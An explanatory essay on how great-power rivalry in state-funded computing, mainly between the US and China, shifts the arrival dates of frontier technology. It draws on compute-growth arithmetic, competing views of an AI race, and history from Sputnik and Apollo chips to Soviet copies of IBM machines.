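# How great-power rivalry in state-funded computing affects the pace of frontier technology

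## State money, advanced computing and what moves a technology's date

Great-power rivalry in computing is the contest between large states, at present chiefly the United States and China, to have the most capable computers, the factories that make their chips and the research behind both. Public money funds much of it. Governments buy supercomputers, subsidise chip plants and fund quantum physics for their own purposes and also, sometimes mainly, because a rival does. The effect on when a technology arrives is less obvious. Rivalry between two states pursuing the same machine might bring it years sooner, delay it because they hinder each other, or change only which state gets it and not the date.

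Frontier technology here means the most capable version anyone has built of a technology in advanced computing or AI. A timeline is the expected date at which a technology reaches a stated capability. The claim that "rivalry shortens timelines" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which capability and who reaches it.

### The machines, and why states pay for them

A supercomputer consists of many processors, connected by very fast links, that work on one problem at once. Engineers measure its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), roughly the number of additions and multiplications it can do each second on numbers with a decimal point. A desktop computer performs about 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP/s, while an exascale machine performs at least 10^18 on 64-bit numbers. Compute is the computing power a task uses, measured either as total operations or as operations per second.

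The processors are chips, small pieces of silicon with up to many billions of microscopic switches. An advanced chip has very small, densely packed switches, which do more work for the same electricity. A general-purpose processor can follow almost any sequence of instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of similar calculations at once, which suits AI because AI mainly multiplies large grids of numbers. A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print circuits onto silicon discs, layer upon layer, in rooms almost free of dust. A leading fab costs many billions of dollars, takes years to build and depends on equipment that very few companies can make, so fabs are an obvious target for state subsidies and for efforts to hold back a rival.

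A quantum computer works differently from all of these. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a blend of 0 and 1, and a quantum program makes these blends interfere so that wrong answers tend to cancel. This has no known benefit for most tasks, but for a few it should be far faster than any known ordinary method. One of those tasks is factoring very large numbers, and much of the world's encrypted traffic relies on that being difficult. Physical qubits are fragile and make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit.

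States fund advanced computing for several reasons. One is weapons development, since simulations can stand in for nuclear tests. El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, helps the US government develop and maintain its warheads, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported from Reuters. Another is code-breaking, which drew intelligence agencies to fast computers long before anyone had built a qubit. Industry matters too, since chips go into cars, telephones and missiles, and a country without fabs has to rely on someone else's. States also seek prestige. When a Chinese machine topped the world supercomputer ranking in June 2026, the Associated Press (2026) noted that people sometimes read the list as a measure of national technological prowess. The day before, President Trump had signed an order meant to put the United States ahead of China in quantum computing.

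### Two kinds of speed

These buyers do not all need the same machine, and the word "fastest" hides the difference.

The 64-bit format that scientists use to store numbers has one bit for the sign, 11 for the size of the number and 52 for its digits. It reaches about 10^308 and keeps about sixteen digits. A common 8-bit format has four bits for size and three for digits, so its largest number is 448, and the next number it can hold after 1 is 1.125. The survey *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) compares the formats and explains that scientists prefer 64 bits because they make it fairly easy to get robust, accurate answers. A simulation of weather or of an explosion takes many steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors can accumulate. A neural network tolerates much coarser numbers. Circuits that multiply numbers with fewer bits also take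 up less silicon and use less power, so a designer can fit far more of them on a chip.

The TOP500 ranks machines by LINPACK, a test that times them solving a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) shows that LINPACK scores reveal little about AI performance. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores, 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because it has GPUs and Fugaku has none. LineShine, the Chinese machine that topped the list in June 2026, has no GPUs either. It came fourth on a test that mixes higher- and lower-precision arithmetic, which El Capitan led, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

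The ratio of AI speed to scientific speed also varies from chip to chip. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's B200 at 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second in matrix multiplication and the newer B300 at 1.3 trillion. The B300 is thousands of times faster at 8 bits than at 64. Nvidia gave up scientific speed for AI speed because AI customers buy most of the chips.

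Researchers disagree about whether scientific computing still needs true 64-bit hardware. Software can build a 64-bit matrix product out of many low-precision ones, a method called Ozaki emulation, and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that this largely removes the need for such hardware. The paper also notes that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has named emulation as its fallback. Świrydowicz and colleagues reply that emulation helps only with large, dense matrix products, which they put at less than 10% of scientific computing, and that it can triple the memory a job needs. They work for AMD, Nvidia's competitor, so their claims call for some caution, but their point about the kinds of arithmetic doesn't depend on whose chip is better. Either way, a government that wants to simulate warheads now buys from a market built around other customers' needs, and a lead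 in either low-precision or 64-bit speed is poor evidence of a lead in the other.

### What a race can change

People who argue over rivalry and timelines often talk past each other, because they have different effects in mind.

Rivalry can change both the world frontier date, the day anyone first reaches a capability, and the date each country reaches it. These dates need not move together. A crash programme that cuts a country's lag from ten years to five makes a great difference to that country but may not change the frontier date.

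Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper on what a pause in AI development would require, has a simple model that pulls these dates apart. A follower advances in two ways: by its own research, and by diffusion, which is whatever it picks up from the leader. Written out in words,

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level),

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 11% in Gan's scenario. The follower there starts six months behind and owes 81% of its initial progress to diffusion. If the leader stops dead, the follower still needs twelve months to draw level, since there is less and less to copy as the gap closes. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from another group's scenario, and he is clear that the numbers illustrate and do not measure anything. The structure is the useful part. Cut diffusion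 and the follower's date slips while the world frontier date stays where it was. Slow the leader and both dates slip.

That equation leaves out what most people mean by a race, since Gan's leader does not speed up when the follower is close. If real leaders do, then helping or hindering the follower does change the frontier date, and we need evidence to tell how strongly leaders react.

Rivalry can also change which research a state funds. A fixed budget can go to 64-bit machines or AI clusters, to code-breaking or chemistry, and a state that watches its rival may copy the rival's choice whether or not it was a good one. One technology then arrives sooner and another later, so the date of either one shows only part of the effect.

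Rivalry may also determine who can use a technology, even when it doesn't change the date the technology arrives. A new chip may be available to every university in the world or only to one country's laboratories. Researchers who don't own the chips can rent them over the internet, but Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand AI chips, even briefly, can cost more than academic groups can pay.

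### The channels

State rivalry reaches technology through a handful of channels, and each has its own way of disappointing.

Research grants pay for work that companies would underfund because much of the benefit goes to firms or countries that did not pay for the research. Economists call these benefits spillovers. They help bring forward the world frontier date, but they can weaken the advantage a government hoped to gain by funding the research.

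State purchases give a company a guaranteed customer for something nobody has built yet. In 1955 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory asked for a computer a hundred times faster than any in existence. IBM responded with Stretch, which it finished in 1961. Stretch fell well short of that target, but Los Alamos bought it anyway, and IBM later developed a machine for code-breakers from it. The purchase still produced a new class of computer, which suggests that these programmes should not be judged by their slogans.

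Subsidies lower the cost of building, most visibly for fabs. The effect of subsidies, grants and purchases depends on additionality, the research or building that happens only because the state paid. If a company would have built the same plant with its own money, the subsidy does not change when the technology arrives. Public money can also attract private money into the same activity (crowding in), or bid up the price of scarce engineers and chips until private firms do less (crowding out).

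A state can deny technology to a rival through export controls or decoupling. Export controls are legal limits on selling a technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. They predate the current rivalry, and Brookings' *How countries are leveraging computing power* gives the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen states that restricts sales of supercomputers with military uses. Decoupling goes further by deliberately cutting trade, supply or research ties between rival states. In Gan's terms, denial lowers both the follower's own research and diffusion, but it can also push the follower to build its own version of what it used to buy.

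Secrecy protects a lead by reducing what others can copy, but it also makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's progress. Chinese owners stopped reporting machines to the TOP500 in 2022, which Pilz and colleagues presume was to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions. A state that cannot see its rival's machines has to estimate their capacity and may well overestimate it.

### A worked example

How much time can any of this buy? For a capability that depends mainly on compute, a short formula gives a first answer. Suppose the capability needs R times as much compute as the largest efforts use today, and that compute grows by a factor g every year. After t years compute has grown by g multiplied by itself t times. The capability arrives when that product equals R, which gives

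t = ln R / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

We can measure g fairly well. *Trends in AI*, a running set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, shows the compute behind the largest language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a capability that needs 100 times today's compute is ln 100 / ln 5 = 2.9 years away.

If a government spends a large one-off sum that doubles the compute in use, and growth then continues at fivefold a year, the doubling saves ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. If a trade war or chip shortage instead lowers growth from fivefold to threefold a year, the wait for a hundredfold increase in compute becomes ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years, which is 1.3 years longer.

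| Case | Wait if the capability needs 100 times today's compute | Wait if it needs 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth a year | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Fivefold growth after a one-off doubling | 2.4 years | 5.3 years |
| Sixfold growth | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Threefold growth | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |

The right-hand column shows why lasting changes in growth matter more than one-off sums. A doubling saves five months however far off the goal is, while a change in growth shifts the date more the longer it lasts. The doubling has the larger effect only for the nearest goals. Once a capability needs more than about four and a half times today's compute, the fall to threefold growth adds more delay than the doubling saves. To cancel that delay for a capability that needs a hundred times today's compute, a government would have to multiply the world's leading efforts by 4.3 all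 at once.

Most state programmes are one-off in this sense. A supercomputer adds its compute when it opens and then ages. Even a new fab, which makes chips for years, raises the level of supply without changing the growth rate unless more or better fabs follow. To change g, a government has to affect something that repeats, such as how quickly chip designs improve or how much investors are willing to add each year. The same is true of denial. Stopping one shipment delays a rival by some months, while a lasting gap in chip-making equipment sets it back further every year.

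By the same formula, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same fivefold annual growth reaches the technology ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years after the leader if it can copy nothing.

A drop to threefold growth is plausible. Part of the recent growth came from longer training runs, which have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a sensible maximum of nine months around 2027. Without that lengthening, fivefold growth would become about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI argues that once the leading laboratories hold a large share of the world's chips, they can't outgrow the total for long.

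Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold for the growth rate. Over that range, the wait for a hundredfold increase runs from 2.6 to 3.3 years. This nine-month spread is larger than the five months attributed to a government's one-off doubling, so an observer who looked only at the arrival date could not tell whether the doubling had made any difference.

### What the formula leaves out

Better algorithms are the largest omission. They let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so R shrinks over time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3.5 each year. With compute also growing fivefold a year, the hundredfold increase takes 1.6 years instead of 2.9.

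Whitfill and colleagues conclude that compute matters more than it may seem, because progress in algorithms depends on it too. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI progress. On their figures, a fall to threefold growth would delay the hundredfold increase by about nine months. The delay would be only about four months if algorithms kept improving at their old pace, and the other five come from experiments that researchers could not run. They assume that compute, and never the supply of researchers, limits the search for algorithms. This rules out a future in which AI systems do the research and progress speeds up on existing chips. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin, since it covers only two families of models and trends that stop in 2025.

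The hundredfold increase takes 2.0 years instead of 1.6 if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, and 2.4 years if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

The model also leaves out talent. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to it, the result holds only if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute. A government can raise or lower that number through visas and universities, without buying any chips. The Brookings commentary, which is several years old, argued that the United States' wealth pays for machines but has little bearing on whether the country can attract the people it needs.

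Electricity supply and construction time limit how quickly money can expand computing. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI machines doubled every year. If that trend continued, the largest would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Bigger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds about a year of lead time, enough to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A subsidy may not bring the date forward if the grid connection is still three years away.

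R is the least certain of these numbers. Nobody knows how much compute a given capability will need, and some capabilities may need something other than compute. If the true multiple is 1,000 rather than 100, the date at fivefold growth is 1.4 years later, a slightly longer delay than the one caused by growth falling to threefold.

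## Three views of what rivalry does to the pace of technology

People hold three broad views about how great-power rivalry affects when a technology arrives. On the speed-up view, fear of a rival makes a government spend more and sooner, so the technology arrives earlier. On the slow-down view, rivals delay it by wasting effort and obstructing each other. On the private-money view, companies now set the pace, and states mostly influence what gets built and who may use it. Hardly anyone defends these views as claims about dates, because advocates usually use them to argue for or against a policy, and they leave several steps of the argument unstated.

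### Fear and the open budget

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read case for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people, and the superintelligence far beyond human ability that he expects to follow it. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a state programme to get to AGI first. Put in order, the argument runs:

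1. The first country with superintelligence gains a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", in Aschenbrenner's words.
2. The rival could be that country. Aschenbrenner thinks China can "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms" once its leaders take AGI seriously.
3. A government that believes this will pay for what it would otherwise refuse. The Commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.
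4. The government will buy the technology before anyone else has a use for it, so developers need not wait for a market.
5. It will pay for several approaches at once, because backing only the wrong one could lose the race.
6. More money, a certain buyer and more attempts bring the technology forward.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Commission's proposal as a sign of how far the idea of a race has taken hold, and opposes the proposal. Aschenbrenner writes at length about the military stakes and China's prospects but says little about budgets or buyers. The steps in the argument about a first buyer and parallel attempts come from the comparison to the Manhattan Project, in which the US government was the bomb's only customer and paid for several ways of making its fuel at the same time.

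A second country's programme brings the world frontier date forward only to the extent that it tries something new. Suppose one approach has a 30% chance of working within ten years. If four such approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If all four rest on the same doubtful idea, the chance is still 30%, at four times the cost.

Aschenbrenner also describes a leader who speeds up when the follower is close, which Gan's model of leader and follower lacks. He thinks that with a lead of two months, the United States would race ahead with no margin for safety, while with two years it could stop for six months at a critical moment. He therefore wants a wide lead, part of which the leader can use to go more slowly, rather than the earliest possible date. He doesn't measure how strongly leaders react, and his closest example is of a follower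 reacting, in a contest between companies. Google seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and was competing hard a year and a half later.

Some evidence suggests that fear of China led to larger budgets. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence contractors urged it to spend more to counter China. But AI also improved quickly over those years, and the military might have wanted more of it even without a rival. The article adds that soon after publishing, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. That gives him a financial stake in the build-out he recommends, though it doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

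### The cost of doing everything twice

The slow-down view has no comparable manifesto. Its parts come from researchers and business people who doubt the wisdom of cutting scientific and commercial ties with China:

1. Frontier research needs results and people to cross borders. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, observes that "scientific progress has thrived on international partnerships".
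2. Rivals hide their results, so each has to discover what the other already knows.
3. They also cut each other off from parts and skilled people, and each cut invites another. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's responses as a "snowball effect".
4. A country that loses its suppliers spends years learning to make what it used to buy.
5. Governments that want to be seen to win choose targets for display.
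6. Much of the money therefore buys what the world already has, and the frontier moves more slowly than the same money would have moved it with borders open.

That conclusion depends on what rivalry is compared with. A race may well deliver a technology later than cooperation with an equal budget would, but earlier than if neither government were interested. Those who argue that rivalry speeds up technology are comparing it with indifference, while opponents of decoupling are comparing it with cooperation. Both could be right, but they would still disagree about whether governments would spend as much on a joint project as on a race.

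Chip-making is the clearest case of repeated work. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies almost all of the machines that print circuits on chips, and under American pressure the Netherlands withholds export licences for China. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis for the Austrian institute oiip, describes how former ASML engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen reverse-engineered the company's most advanced type of machine. As of June 2026 it was unclear whether their version fully worked. If it does, China will have made up years of lost ground, but by copying a machine that ASML already sells. The frontier would advance only later, if the two suppliers went on to compete.

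The evidence on people is less clear. Späth cites estimates that fewer than 1,000 researchers can build and advance frontier AI models, and says training such a researcher takes about a decade. China reportedly restricts foreign travel for people in advanced AI work. The United States put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for foreign technology workers. Applications from the wider technology sector fell sharply, but the richest AI laboratories paid the fee and applied for more visas. Such a barrier can reduce the research that frontier technology will depend on in ten years while barely affecting today's leading firms.

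China's LineShine, the top-ranked supercomputer with no GPUs, is a fair example of a target pursued for display when it comes to AI, though it has value for scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic.

### Companies at the front

Holders of the private-money view think that both of these arguments look at the wrong budget:

1. Companies own most of the machines. Späth, using figures from Pilz and colleagues, puts the private share of the world's AI computing at 80% in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, and describes the leading models as "all in private hands".
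2. Companies build in order to earn money and to beat each other, and would do so without a foreign enemy.
3. State programmes are small beside this, so even a large increase in them moves the total only a little.
4. Companies tell a story about racing China because it gets them contracts, permits and relief from regulation.
5. State rivalry therefore changes the direction of the work and access to it more than its speed.

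If governments doubled their AI computing overnight, the largest AI efforts would reach a given size about six weeks sooner. This assumes that the public share of those efforts is 20%, the same as the public share of all AI computing. Total compute would then rise by a fifth, which at fivefold growth a year saves ln 1.2 / ln 5 = 0.11 years. In 2019, with a public share of 60%, the same doubling would have saved three and a half months. The calculation treats all the machines as one pool, so it would understate the effect of a programme that put its whole budget into a single giant effort. The line between public and private money is also blurred. Späth notes that Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project led by American technology firms, includes an investment fund owned by the United Arab Emirates.

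Transformer traces the story about China back to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. AI Now Institute's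 *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly concludes that industry has been the main user of the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s, chiefly to resist regulation.

But officials also had their own security reasons. In a review of academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the idea comes largely from officials and commentators who see AI's military uses as vital to national security. The export controls of October 2022 fit this finding better than the view that companies had captured policy. The Biden administration imposed them a month before ChatGPT came out, and they cost American chip companies sales. Nvidia has called such controls misguided, and a trade body for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger ones. Industry did play a part, since a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had called for tighter controls on chip-making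 equipment the year before. Anthropic also wants strict controls in order to beat China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its chips. Since companies use the goal of beating China to support opposite policies, that goal can't by itself have produced either policy.

Transformer's article calls for some care because the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the institutions that, according to the article, shaped Biden's China policy. The article discloses this. It also draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whose essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction" is the best-known attack on the race story, so the article and the essay are not independent sources.

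Successful lobbying might even support the speed-up view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns against "Regulation Sacrifice", its name for the belief that a state should minimise any rule that might slow its developers because outrunning the rival matters more. But if a permit is holding up a data centre, a government that waives it out of fear of China gets the data centre running sooner without spending anything. State rivalry can then affect the pace of technology through private money, which a count of public budgets will miss.

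### What would settle the argument

The three views differ on whether rivalry brings in money that would not otherwise have been spent, whether state-funded computers are at the frontier, whether denying technology to a rival delays the leader as well as the rival, and whether the rival is pursuing the same goal.

It is hardest to show that state funding produces extra research where researchers are scarce. Späth reports multi-year contracts worth around $100 million for the most sought-after AI researchers. The Pentagon's AI request for 2024 would have paid for about eighteen such contracts. If more money cannot increase the number of these researchers within a decade, a state that hires them mostly moves them from one laboratory to another. The speed-up view then holds only if the extra money goes to things whose supply it can increase, such as power stations or chip plants.

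Governments still own the largest computers for simulating nuclear weapons, but in AI they have become customers for commercial products. Späth describes how the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude chatbot and software from Palantir to pick over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In AI, governments are therefore buying finished products late, rather than acting as the early, patient buyers described in the speed-up argument.

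As for denial, Phenomenal World (2025), an online journal of political economy, judges that limits on graphics processors were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. UTS cites Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as a home-grown alternative and rates it as comparable to top American products. But Chinese firms might have advanced faster still with a free choice of chips, so a working substitute does not prove that the limits caused no delay. According to Späth, their workaround of combining several older printing machines costs more and is less reliable. Denial can also hurt the leader's side. China was ASML's largest market in 2025, and lost sales there mean less money for the next generation of machines, unless other buyers or governments make up the difference.

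### Whether there is a race, and for what

Some writers deny that the US and China are in an AI race, though they dispute different parts of the idea. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AI will matter a great deal but rejects the idea of a finish line. It holds that Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind an American superintelligence, much as other states followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest isn't a race and that it wouldn't be worth running if it were.

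Späth takes the opposite side. His subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", means that most countries are not in the race. Between the United States and China, he calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" and says the second-placed country's loss compounds over time. This is in tension with his own report that freely available models catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months, partly through distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. A lead of at most six months is decisive only if something dramatic happens in that time.

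*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an essay in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point speed up AI research so much that the leader can hold or widen its advantage indefinitely. He considers it a fiction, however, that two governments are already racing towards that point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also deny that a race has begun, though they accept that the rhetoric has shifted towards one.

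The evidence about China matters most here, and Transformer has collected a good deal of it. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's fullest statement of its AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its aims are to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main planning agency likens AI to the steam engine and electricity, which greatly benefited many countries that had not invented them. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state-run drive for AGI would probably require.

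The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but these companies have far less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, sees the Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and physical machinery, partly because chips are scarce and partly because the Chinese government prefers it. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and expect AGI to need a body that acts in the physical world. Parallel attempts are less likely to all fail if they take different approaches, so by this reasoning China's work is more valuable to the world frontier than a copy of the American approach would be.

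Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, and Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to mobilise only once AI's progress became impossible to ignore. More than two years later, after much progress in AI, Rendall and colleagues still find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This is stronger evidence against his timing than against his reasoning. The American goal is also unsettled. David Sacks, while Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Winning by Sacks's definition depends on exports and adoption, which is close to what Beijing's plan describes.

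China and the United States both want domestic suppliers of chip-making equipment, and their policies to get them don't depend on anyone's belief in superintelligence. China now requires its chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they add capacity, and the United States is trying to build up its own lithography companies.

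## Rival computing programmes from Sputnik to the Fifth Generation project

Fear of the Soviet Union, and later of Japan, drew the US government into computing several times between 1957 and the late 1980s. The Soviet Union had to decide how to respond to IBM. We know roughly how these programmes turned out, but it is harder to say what would have happened without the rival, because companies and other agencies had often already started the same work.

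### Sputnik and ARPA

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Early the next year the US Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to prevent similar surprises. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, calls the agency "a direct outgrowth of the Sputnik scare".

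ARPA began as the Pentagon's space agency, lost that role once NASA opened in 1958, and created a computing office only in 1962, partly because President Kennedy had asked for better systems for commanding the armed forces. The office's first head, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, also wanted people to work with computers directly and to use them for communication as much as for calculation.

ARPA's computing office had a small budget, $9 million in 1962 and $23 million in 1970. Project MAC at MIT received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 and worked on time-sharing, in which one large computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. By 1967 some 20 firms were competing to sell time-sharing to businesses. Researchers at Bell Laboratories, frustrated with the project's complicated software, later wrote Unix, a much simpler operating system that spread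 through universities and then industry. ARPA also paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which grew from four nodes in 1970 to 23 in 1971.

Computerworld's *Happy birthday, Sputnik! (Thanks for the Internet)* overstates Sputnik's role when it says that Licklider's funding shaped almost every major branch of information technology, "all ultimately in reaction to the little Soviet satellite". In the 1950s the US government was already paying for about three-quarters of the computer field, largely because of the Soviet atomic bomb and the Korean War. MIT had a time-sharing system running in 1961, before Licklider took office, with money from the civilian National Science Foundation. Fong's *ARPA Does Windows* also lists the Air Force, Army, Navy and NASA among the backers of the technologies behind the personal computer. Time-sharing would very likely have arrived without Sputnik,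 though perhaps later and on fewer machines, but much of the earlier work would have lacked a sponsor if there had been no Soviet threat at all.

ARPA's main contribution was the way it spent money. A programme manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, and could then support a whole university group for years. Rivalry helped to create that freedom but wasn't enough to preserve it. In 1969 Congress barred the military from funding research without a direct military use. By 1975 Pentagon support for mathematics and computer science had fallen to its lowest level in two decades, although the Soviet Union was still a rival.

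### Missiles and moonships as customers

The first integrated circuits, or chips, went on sale in the early 1960s. They were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1962*, missiles and spacecraft were among the few uses in which the chips' small size and low power consumption made up for these drawbacks.

NASA announced in 1962 that the prototype computer for its Apollo moon missions would use chips made by Fairchild. Soon afterwards the Air Force chose chips to guide its Minuteman II nuclear missile, and Texas Instruments won the contract to develop 13 custom circuits for it. FedTech (2018) quotes one analyst, Slomovic, who credits these two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production.

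Apollo probably bought some 60% of American chip output only in the early 1960s. NASA gives that share for 1963, but by 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer, according to the Computer History Museum. Apollo's share must by then have been below half, and output was far larger. Popular accounts get this wrong by applying the 60% to a longer period. FedTech (2019), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, says Apollo bought a million or more chips, some 60% of American output, between 1962 and 1967.

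The price of chips for Apollo fell about eighteenfold in seven years, from $29.10 in April 1962 to $1.58 in 1969, and the later chips did more and failed less. The 1969 price comes from *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, a forum thread that reposts an article about Apollo. The thread also gives $1,000 a chip for the first order and $15 in 1963, but EEJournal explains that the $1,000 chips were hand-built parts from Texas Instruments. The $29.10 is what Fairchild was already charging the Apollo designers for mass-produced chips, which it delivered from stock within days.

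Large orders lower prices partly because chip makers learn by making chips. *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports a steep learning curve in chip production, with a significant part of what one firm learns spilling over to others. The military and NASA were therefore paying for experience that made chips cheaper for later customers.

We can estimate very roughly how much time this saved. According to the forum thread, the government's share of chip output was 100% in 1962, 85% in 1963 and 1964, and 72% in 1965, when volume was twenty times that of 1962. If growth was steady, output rose about 2.7-fold a year and the government took about 77% of all the chips made in those four years. Without the government's purchases, and with private purchases unchanged, the industry's total output by 1965 would have been 4.4 times smaller. At 2.7-fold growth, it would have needed ln 4.4 / ln 2.7,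 or about a year and a half, to make up the difference. The real delay would probably have been longer, because many private customers arrived only after government purchases had brought the price down. The shares are also second-hand figures, so the estimate is not very reliable.

Rivalry made integrated circuits cheap sooner but didn't speed up their invention, since companies had invented them before the Minuteman II or Apollo programmes ordered any. The link to the rival is unusually direct, because without the Soviet Union the United States would not have built Minuteman II and probably would not have hurried to reach the moon.

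### Copying IBM

Competition with the West led the Soviet Union to imitate Western computers. Its BESM-6, a home-grown computer of the 1960s, came close to the best Western machines but did not pass them, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). In 1964 IBM introduced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Soviet planners decided to reproduce it under the name Ryad and hoped to have 35,000 copies working across the Warsaw Pact by 1980.

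Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union decided to adopt IBM's design. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision almost exactly ten years earlier, around the time System/360 came out. The official history gives December 1969, when the Soviet Union and its East European partners signed an agreement to build the machines together. A CIA report dates the announcement to 1967 and infers that work on some models had begun before the final choice of IBM's design, which was apparently made in 1969. Cappiello, in a University of Maryland thesis on Soviet computing, also puts the "make-or-take decision" in 1967.

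The date of the Soviet decision to copy IBM's machines bears on whether Western export controls prompted it. Controls were in force throughout the 1960s and must have made the machines harder to buy. But one of the best-known refusals came much later, when the copying was well under way by any of the dates given for the decision. President Carter's administration denied a licence to sell Moscow a Cyber 76, a powerful American computer, after Defense Department scientists became alarmed. Time reported that an earlier model in the same line was interpreting satellite data and deciphering codes for the Pentagon and the National Security Agency.

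Several countries built Ryad computers in quantity. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, describes Ryad as effectively a reverse-engineered System/360, backward by the Western and Japanese standards of the day but of considerable technological and economic importance.

In Gan's leader-follower model, a follower that gives up its own research and only copies never catches up. Each year it advances by a fraction δ of the gap between them. The gap stops changing when this advance equals the leader's progress, so it settles at the leader's speed divided by δ. If δ is a fifth, the follower ends up permanently five years behind.

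Without the Cold War, the Soviet bloc might have bought its computers from IBM, as much of Western Europe did, and had better machines sooner. Or its engineers might have kept developing their own designs. Only the second could have mattered much to the world frontier, because cloning the previous decade's best-selling mainframe, as the bloc did, involved no new ideas.

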